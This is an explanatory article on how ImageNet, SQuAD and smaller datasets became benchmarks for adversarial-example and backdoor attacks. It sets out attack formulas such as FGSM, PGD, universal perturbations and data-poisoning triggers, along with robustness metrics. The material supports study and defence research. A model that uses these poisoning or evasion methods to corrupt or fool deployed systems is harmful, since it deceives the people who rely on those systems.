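# ImageNet, SQuAD and the benchmark datasets used to test adversarial and backdoor attacks

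## What are adversarial and backdoor attacks, and why are they tested on shared datasets?

Adversarial and backdoor attacks are two ways to deliberately make a machine-learning model give wrong answers. In an adversarial attack, an attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, so slightly that a person still sees the same thing but the trained model gets it wrong. In a backdoor attack, an attacker interferes with the model's training to plant a hidden rule, for instance that any road sign with a certain sticker is a speed-limit sign.

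Researchers test both kinds of attack, and the defences against them, on a small number of public datasets. The best known for images is ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. In security papers, the name usually refers to ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class subset used in a yearly challenge from 2012. The best known for language is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a passage from the paragraph. Much everyday experimenting uses smaller image sets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), and that only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1k. Papers that do use ImageNet rarely use all of it, which Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial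 Examples*, attribute to its size.

People study these attacks partly because some systems have real adversaries, such as spammers trying to get mail past a filter. Other systems have none, but their makers still want to know the worst that can happen, and random testing is a poor way to find out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas someone who searches for it may well find it. The attacks are also of scientific interest because small alterations to inputs can reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even on some tasks where models match or beat people.

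### Classifiers, test sets and benchmarks

A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for each class and returns the class with the highest one. The probabilities also depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers on a training set, a collection of examples with known labels, as close as possible to those labels.

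A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers measure it on examples that were not used in training. They also try many designs and settings and keep the best. If they choose by the final test score, that score overstates how well the network handles new examples, so they usually choose with a validation set and keep a separate test set for the final score. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has half of its images in a basic training set and a quarter each in a validation set and a test set. A camera in a moving car photographed each sign many times, so GTSRB keeps all the pictures of one physical sign in the same set. Otherwise, the test set would have contained near-copies of training images.

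A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed task, test set and score, which people use to compare methods. The same traffic-sign project shows why benchmarks are useful. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier systems and found one that was 94% accurate on 23 classes of sign, another that was 97% accurate on six classes, and a third that was up to 95% accurate on only 98 British images. Each group had used its own data, most of it unpublished, so nobody could tell which system was best. Stallkamp and colleagues released their images and set up a public leaderboard.

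GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic sign. Hugging Face, an online repository of datasets and models, lists 39,209 training and 12,630 test images. MNIST is older and simpler, with small grey images of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* to people who want to try learning methods without spending much effort on preparing data. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and 10,000 of the images are set aside for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images for each class.

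None of the four datasets was originally made for security testing. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10's makers wanted it for evaluating generative models, which produce images instead of labelling them. Stanford University offered Tiny ImageNet to students on a computer-vision course who had no project idea of their own.

### Adversarial examples

Take an image x whose correct label is y. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the classifier f if

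‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

In words, x′ is close to x and the classifier gets it wrong. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. As Carlini and colleagues state explicitly, the definition assumes that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so y is still the right label for x′. Some papers also require the classifier to label the original x correctly. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, and the second condition becomes f(x′) = t.

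The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 of these values (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

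The L-infinity and L2 measures can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite order. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values by 0.03, which is less than eight steps on the 255-step scale, the L-infinity size of the change is 0.03 and its L2 size is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66. If the attacker instead moves one value from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, both sizes are 1. The faint change to the whole picture is therefore within an L-infinity budget of 0.03 but exceeds an L2 budget of 1.2, while the reverse is true of the single bright dot.

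The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Cryptographers do the same, publishing their method and keeping secret only a key that is easy to replace. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or very easy to refute, because an attacker without limits could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a claim. If researchers claim that a defence withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack whose changes are measured by L-infinity may show that the defence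 is of little practical use, but it does not refute their claim.

Models tested against this kind of attack get two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a model correctly labels 950 of 1,000 test images, for a clean accuracy of 95%. An attacker then searches within the budget for a version of each of those 950 images that the model gets wrong, and succeeds for 400. The model still gets 550 of the 1,000 right, so its robust accuracy is 55%.

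A second attacker with a better search then breaks another 150, which lowers robust accuracy to 40% even though the model has not changed.

Counting the images that have no adversarial example within the budget would require checking every candidate. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 15 levels, so the number of possible altered images has more than 3,600 digits, which is too many to check. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound, and the true figure may be lower.

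### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe a customer who cannot afford to train a large network and pays someone else to do it. The customer sends the trainer the training data and a description of the network, gets the trained weights back, and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images the trainer never saw. A dishonest trainer therefore wants a model that passes this check but misbehaves whenever an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. In their road-sign example, the model classifies signs normally, except that it classifies a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed-limit sign.

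The common way to plant such a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. Out of N training examples the attacker picks M and puts the trigger on each. For a patch of pixels, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the altered image as

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m.

Here p is the pattern, m is a mask, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image's pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. The fraction M/N is the poisoning rate. Some papers also write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the labels of the M images to a chosen class. The network then trains on many ordinary examples and a few that all teach the same shortcut, so it learns both the normal task and the shortcut. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, so someone checking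 the data for mislabelled images will not find any.

Testers score a backdoor by clean accuracy, defined above, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 1%, and relabels them all "airplane". If the trained model correctly classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the square to the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes. If the model labels 8,910 of them "airplane", the attack success rate is 99%. The tester excludes the 1,000 real airplane images because a model without a backdoor would also label them "airplane", and including them would give that model an attack success rate of about 10%.

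Nguyen and Tran built a backdoor attack in which a second network generates a different trigger for every image. They report 94.65% clean accuracy and 99.32% attack success on CIFAR-10, and 99.27% clean accuracy and 99.84% attack success on GTSRB. A backdoored model needs high clean accuracy as well as high attack success, because a customer would reject a model that did poorly on clean images.

The two attacks differ in when they happen and in what the attacker has to control. An adversarial attacker acts after training and can change only the inputs. He must exploit weaknesses left by honest training, which is why Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", and he usually has to compute a new alteration for each image. A backdoor attacker needs access to some of the training data, the training procedure or the weights before the model is in use. After that, he only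 has to show the model a trigger, which he designed himself and could make as inconspicuous as he liked. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a cure for adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially. Standard test sets contain no adversarial alterations or triggers, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal whether a model is vulnerable to either attack.

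### What the dataset contributes to a result

A figure such as "55% robust accuracy" depends on the model, the attack and the dataset. To compare defences, two groups need the same starting images, the same definition of a correct answer and the same limit on what the attacker may do. The easiest way to get all of these is to use a dataset that everyone already has, but strictly speaking, the result then holds only for that dataset.

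The inputs come from the test set, and every score is an average over them. Even when researchers can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image, as they can for some networks, Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover only a specific list of images.

The dataset also determines the labels. In CIFAR-10, "truck" means only big trucks, and Krizhevsky notes that pickup trucks belong neither there nor under "automobile", so a classifier trained on it has no correct label for a pickup. The number of classes affects what a score means. Random guessing gets about 10% right on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, so a robust accuracy of 10% is no better than chance on the first but 20 times chance on the second. Some errors are also more serious than others, which a success rate can hide. Many GTSRB classes are speed limits that differ only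 in their digits, and an untargeted attack gets the same credit for changing one limit into another as for changing a stop sign into a speed limit.

What counts as a small change also depends on the dataset. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows an L2 change of at most 0.84 on an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, but 1.66 on a CIFAR-10 image and 3.33 on a Tiny ImageNet image. The white square of 3 by 3 pixels covers 1.1% of an MNIST image and 0.2% of a Tiny ImageNet image. The content of the images matters too, because MNIST digits are mostly plain light strokes on a dark background and stay legible under changes that would spoil a photograph.

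Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well, but defend them as precise enough to work with. They think a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. They did not test this claim, and even if it is true, a model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture. In other fields, the size of the change matters little. An attacker can rewrite as much of a malicious program as he likes, provided it still does its damage. Text has no pixel values, so researchers who attack models on SQuAD need another way to ensure that a change to the paragraph leaves the correct answer the same.

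## How were ImageNet and SQuAD made, and how did they become standard?

The ImageNet and SQuAD teams built their datasets in much the same way, seven years apart. Each team took a large free source of material, photographs on the web for ImageNet and Wikipedia articles for SQuAD, and paid crowd workers to label it. Both datasets then became the basis of public contests with secret test answers. The SQuAD team cited ImageNet as an example of how a large, realistic dataset can advance a field.

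### Building ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) started from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a tree. One branch runs from mammal through carnivore, dog and working dog to husky. WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of them, or about 50 million in all. Each category is a meaning rather than a word, so pictures of river banks and financial banks belong to separate categories.

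The team then collected candidate photographs by typing each category's synonyms into several image search engines. A search engine usually returned no more than about a thousand results, so they added words from higher up the tree ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidates per category on average. Most were wrong, because only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time.

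To sort the candidate images, the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays users for small online tasks. Each worker saw a set of images with the definition of a category and marked the ones that contained the object. The team encouraged workers to accept images with partly hidden objects or cluttered scenes, to keep the dataset varied.

Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more about narrow categories than broad ones, so the number of votes had to vary. For each category, at least ten workers voted on every image in an initial random sample. From those votes, the team calculated how likely an image was to be correct after each mix of yes and no votes. With two yes votes and no objections, an image was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on the remaining images until the confidence was high enough. If the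 threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would be too few for a Burmese cat because they give only 90% confidence.

A separate group of people checked images from randomly chosen mammal and vehicle categories and found that 99.7% were correct. That figure covers only whether the labelled object is in the picture, not whether another label would fit equally well. Later audits found more faults than it suggests.

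The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 it had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, short of the planned 50 million images.

### ImageNet-1k and the yearly challenge

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest that turned part of this collection into a benchmark. The organisers modelled it on PASCAL VOC, an older European contest that had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010. The first ImageNet challenge, held that year, had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images.

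The organisers first picked classes at random from ImageNet and then removed the obscure ones. No class could contain another, so the list could not include both "husky" and "dog". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and they kept the list unchanged after that. An attack that makes a model mistake one terrier for another therefore counts as a success on ImageNet-1k, just as one that makes a model mistake one speed limit sign for another does on the traffic-sign benchmark.

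ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. The organisers collected new photographs in the same way for the validation set (50,000 images) and the test set (100,000). They kept the test labels secret and scored entries on their own server. Researchers who calculate their own scores generally use the validation set, because its labels are public.

Checking every training image for every class would have meant more than a billion questions, so each image has only one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a model cannot know which of the two the organisers had in mind. They therefore let a model give five answers. If Cᵢ is the label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the model's five answers, then

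top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where N is the number of images and d is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they do not. In other words, top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five answers is right. Top-1 error counts only the answer in which the model is most confident, and top-1 accuracy is 100% minus top-1 error. If a model's first answer for the strawberry picture is "apple" and its second is "strawberry", it is wrong by the top-1 measure and right by the top-5 measure.

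The organisers also tried a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error. The usual definition of an adversarial example, f(x′) ≠ y, corresponds to top-1 error. An attack succeeds by that definition if it moves the correct label from first place to second, but it must move the label to sixth or lower to cause a top-5 error.

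### AlexNet and the models that followed

The winners of the first two contests trained fairly simple classifiers on hand-designed image features. Their top-5 error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. A convolutional network passes small filters over the whole image and learns from the training data which patterns the filters should pick out. AlexNet had 60 million weights and worked directly from the pixels' colour values. The team trained it on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce memorisation of the training data.

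AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4% on the 100,000 test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures, which had an error of 15.3%, and many accounts quote that figure instead. The runner-up used hand-designed features and did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, though the added dog breeds may have made the 2012 contest harder.

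By 2013 most teams were using deep convolutional networks. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 with GoogLeNet and 3.57% in 2015 with ResNet. It was 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for these networks, but does not credit it with their invention. The contest made the improvement hard to dispute, because the rival teams worked on the same task and none of them had the test labels.

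Claims that these models are better than people rest on a test of two people. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked the user to choose five classes. One person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. Of the first person's mistakes, 37% were confusions between similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. ResNet's error of 3.57% is lower than either person's, but much of the human error came from not knowing the list or the dog breeds well enough. The same people did better than GoogLeNet on drawings, toys, photographs with colour filters,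 and small or thin objects.

Pretrained ImageNet models probably became the default targets for attacks because they were easy to obtain. Training one takes a lot of computing, but their makers and other researchers put trained weights online for anyone to download. A downloaded model and some labelled images are all a researcher needs, even for a white-box attack. It also helps that other researchers already know how accurate a well-known network is on clean images, so they don't have to wonder whether the attacker chose an unusually weak one.

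Backdoor researchers save less computation, because they usually have to train or retrain a model for each attack they test. Training on 1.28 million large photographs takes far more computation than training on CIFAR-10, which may be why so few papers on backdoor defences use ImageNet-1k.

### Building SQuAD

SQuAD's makers wanted a large, realistic test of reading comprehension. Existing sets of real questions were small, and MCTest, one of the best known, had only 2,640. The large sets were partly artificial. One had 1.4 million examples, made by deleting names from summaries of news articles for models to fill in.

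Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* from 536 articles, picked at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia, as ranked by the links between articles. They removed pictures, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. They put 80% of the articles in the training set, 10% in the development (or validation) set and 10% in the test set, so all the paragraphs from one article stayed together, as with the pictures of one road sign in GTSRB.

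Crowd workers in the United States and Canada then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text. The researchers paid $9 an hour and suggested spending four minutes per paragraph. They asked workers to write questions in their own words, and disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from repeating the paragraph. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

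Every answer in SQuAD is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. About a third of the answers are names, a fifth are dates or other numbers, and most of the rest are ordinary phrases such as "property damage". The researchers examined 192 questions by hand and found that 64% had a different sentence structure from the passage with the answer, but only 14% required combining several sentences.

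For SQuAD's development and test sets, other crowdworkers answered the same questions, so that each question had at least three answers. The extra answers allowed for harmless differences in where people start and end an answer, and provided a way to measure human performance.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision, p, is the share of the words in the model's answer that are also in the reference, and recall, r, is the share of the reference's words that are also in the model's answer. F1 combines them:

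F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

The development set includes the Wikipedia article on Super Bowl 50, according to Stanford's list of articles. Suppose a question asks who won, the reference is "Denver Broncos", and a model answers "Denver Broncos team". Two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so precision is p = 2/3. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is r = 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several references, the highest F1 against any of them is used. The final score is the average over all questions.

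F1 measures shared words, not meaning. If the reference answer were "Martin Luther" and a model answered "Martin Luther King", the model would score 0.8 despite naming a different person.

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a simple word-matching method, which scored about 20% F1, and a statistical model with hand-designed features, which scored 51.0% F1 and 40.4% exact match. The statistical model picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, so a large part of the difficulty was deciding exactly where the answer began and ended.

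### SQuAD 2.0

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in the paragraph, so a model can do well by choosing the phrase that looks most relevant, without checking that the paragraph supports it. Researchers had already found that adding a distracting sentence to the paragraph could mislead such models. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer to create SQuAD 2.0. The earlier version, SQuAD 1.1, is a small revision of the 2016 release.

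Crowd workers wrote the new questions too. The researchers told them to stay on the paragraph's subject and to make sure the paragraph contained a plausible answer. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a 1937 treaty on whaling, but doesn't name the treaty. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A careless reader would answer with the name of the act, but the right response is to abstain. A model that abstains on such a question scores 1 on both measures, and any other response scores 0.

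The best model tested scored 85.8% F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0. Always abstaining would have scored 48.9%, because nearly half of the test questions have no answer. The researchers also tried generating unanswerable questions automatically, but these were easier to spot. The same type of model scored 67.6% on the development set with questions written by people, compared with 83.0% when unanswerable questions were made by pairing questions with the wrong paragraphs and 89.6% when they were made by swapping names, numbers and words in existing questions. The tempting answers worked as intended, accounting for about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and models.

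| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | of which unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 87,599 | 130,319 | 43,498 |
| Development questions | 10,570 | 11,873 | 5,945 |
| Test questions | 9,533 | 8,862 | 4,332 |

### When did models overtake people on SQuAD?

Estimates of human performance on SQuAD depend on the method used. For the original dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second worker's answer to each question as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as references. This gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreements. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, used a different method and reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD. Stanford's official SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard lists a higher human score of 82.3% exact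 match and 91.2% F1.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang thought the 2016 method probably underestimated people because it relied on one person's answer to each question. For SQuAD 2.0 they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority vote, which scored 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1. This is a tougher standard because a vote cancels out many individual mistakes.

The dates below are those of the earliest leaderboard entries that beat each human score.

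| Human score | Exact match | Models ahead from | F1 | Models ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NewsQA* | not given | | 80.7% | January 2017 |
| SQuAD paper, 2016 | 77.0% | July 2017 | 86.8% | November 2017 |
| Leaderboard, SQuAD 1.1 | 82.3% | January 2018 | 91.2% | September 2018 |
| Leaderboard, SQuAD 2.0 | 86.8% | March 2019 | 89.5% | March 2019 |

The first two rows are rough comparisons because their human and model scores do not come from identical tests. Even so, the date when models overtook people on the original task shifts by 20 months depending on which human F1 score is used. On SQuAD 2.0, the first model to overtake people led by only 0.02 F1 points, ten months after the first entries. The best entries, both from 2021, reached 95.7% F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.2% on SQuAD 2.0.

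### Where the two datasets stand now

Researchers still use ImageNet-1k to test new network designs and commonly report top-1 accuracy on it. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), for instance, uses it for its large-scale experiments. The dataset remains useful after the contest's end because designers can train different networks on the same 1.28 million images and see which one learns most.

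SQuAD's leaderboard, however, has become inactive. In a copy from May 2024, the newest entries date from September 2023 and rank far from the top. As of March 2025, the leaderboard's code had last changed in October 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. Researchers have reused SQuAD's questions in other tests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes a test of whether language models recognise questions that nobody can answer. The test combines 1,032 such questions, collected from websites such as Quora, with 2,337 answerable ones from SQuAD and two other datasets.

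### Why both suited attack research

An attack succeeds only if it makes the model's answer wrong, so researchers need to know the right answer in advance. ImageNet-1k has one official label per image, and SQuAD's reference answers to a question are usually slightly different wordings of the same fact. On SQuAD, a researcher can add a sentence to a paragraph and keep the old reference answer, provided the new sentence doesn't change the correct answer. Judging an attack would be much harder on a task such as summarising an article, which has many good responses, because a changed summary may be just as good as the original.

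Scoring is also automatic. Many attacks try hundreds or thousands of versions of an input before they find one that works, which is too many for people to judge. A short program can compare a predicted class with an ImageNet label, or an answer with SQuAD's few reference phrases, in a fraction of a second. The official test answers for both datasets are secret, so attackers who want to score attacks on their own computers use ImageNet's validation images and SQuAD's development questions. Model builders use the same examples to choose their settings.

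Finally, researchers had plenty of free models to attack. They could download trained ImageNet networks, and anyone who entered the SQuAD contest had to submit the model itself, because Stanford ran it on the secret test set. Stanford's *SQuAD explorer* gives instructions for running leaderboard models on new data through CodaLab, an online service for sharing experiments. A researcher could upload altered paragraphs and test other teams' models on them without training a model.

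## How did image datasets fix the rules for adversarial attacks?

Most research on adversarial images follows the same rules. A researcher takes test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount, and counts how many images the model still classifies correctly. Researchers arrived at these rules between 2013 and 2017, and the datasets they used affected what they measured and how large a change they allowed.

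### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They set no budget. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition ensures that the altered picture is still a valid image. This problem is too hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to find a good approximate solution.

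The attack in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" worked on every image tested, so the paper reports the average size of the change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), instead of a success rate. For AlexNet on 64 ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 255-step scale, and the network classified the altered photographs as ostriches. Two small networks trained on MNIST needed changes of about 0.06, roughly nine times as large.

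Random changes did much less damage. Noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left a network 51% accurate. Altered digits could also fool networks they were not designed for, which researchers call transfer. Of the digits altered to fool the larger of the two small networks, 20.3% also fooled the smaller one, and 6.6% of those altered to fool the smaller one also fooled the larger. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

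### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which they derived from a theory of why the attacks work. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change η to the input x, the total becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

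An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can increase the weighted sum of the values most by adding ε to those with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values, so small changes to many values can add up to a large change in the sum. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so with the same ε and average weight size, the effect would be 192 times as large.

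Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were close enough to linear for this to work on them too. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if the attacker raised that value. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so the attack moves each pixel value up or down by exactly ε. Finding the gradient takes about as much work as one step of training.

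The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda from ImageNet. An ε of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values, was enough to make the network classify it as a gibbon. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 gave a neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

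Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the L-infinity norm, arguing that an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to a change that is smaller than that at every pixel.

FGSM has lasted better than the linearity theory behind it. The 2019 paper *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* describes a way to find where a network stops behaving linearly. It reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

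### One change for many images

FGSM calculates a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any photograph. They looked for a pattern v such that

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ξ is the budget, P is the probability over natural images, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail.

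Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images one by one. If the pattern changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds that to the pattern, and trims the pattern if it exceeds the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern changes the labels of enough images.

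The researchers built each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images and let it change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 255-step scale. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of the validation images. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images for GoogLeNet. The pattern made for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks.

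These figures are fooling ratios, which count every image whose predicted label changes, even if the original prediction was wrong. They are therefore not the same as 100% minus robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one large step, using a gradient that may be right only close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

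xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, L is the loss (J in the previous formula), and α is the step size. If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest value within ε. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. After four steps upward it reaches 108, and further upward steps leave it there, but it can come down if the gradient changes sign.

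*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. Its version starts at a random point within the budget but is otherwise the same as an earlier method, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

To check whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that the experiment didn't rule out rare, hard-to-find exceptions.

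The scores depended heavily on the choice of attack. A CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. All the attacks had the same perturbation budget. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

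### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own defences may not try hard enough to break them. Google Brain therefore organised a contest for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences. The organisers wanted entrants to be able to reuse existing classifiers, but on images that nobody had already tuned a method on. They collected new photographs to fit ImageNet's classes, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final.

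For each batch of 100 images, the organisers picked an L-infinity budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Attackers could not see or query the defences. In the final round, the organisers ran 156 attacks against 107 defences and ranked each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks.

The winning defence, which used a second network to remove the attacker's changes before classifying the image, had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but only 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th. A defence can raise its average by resisting weak attacks, which a real attacker would have no reason to use.

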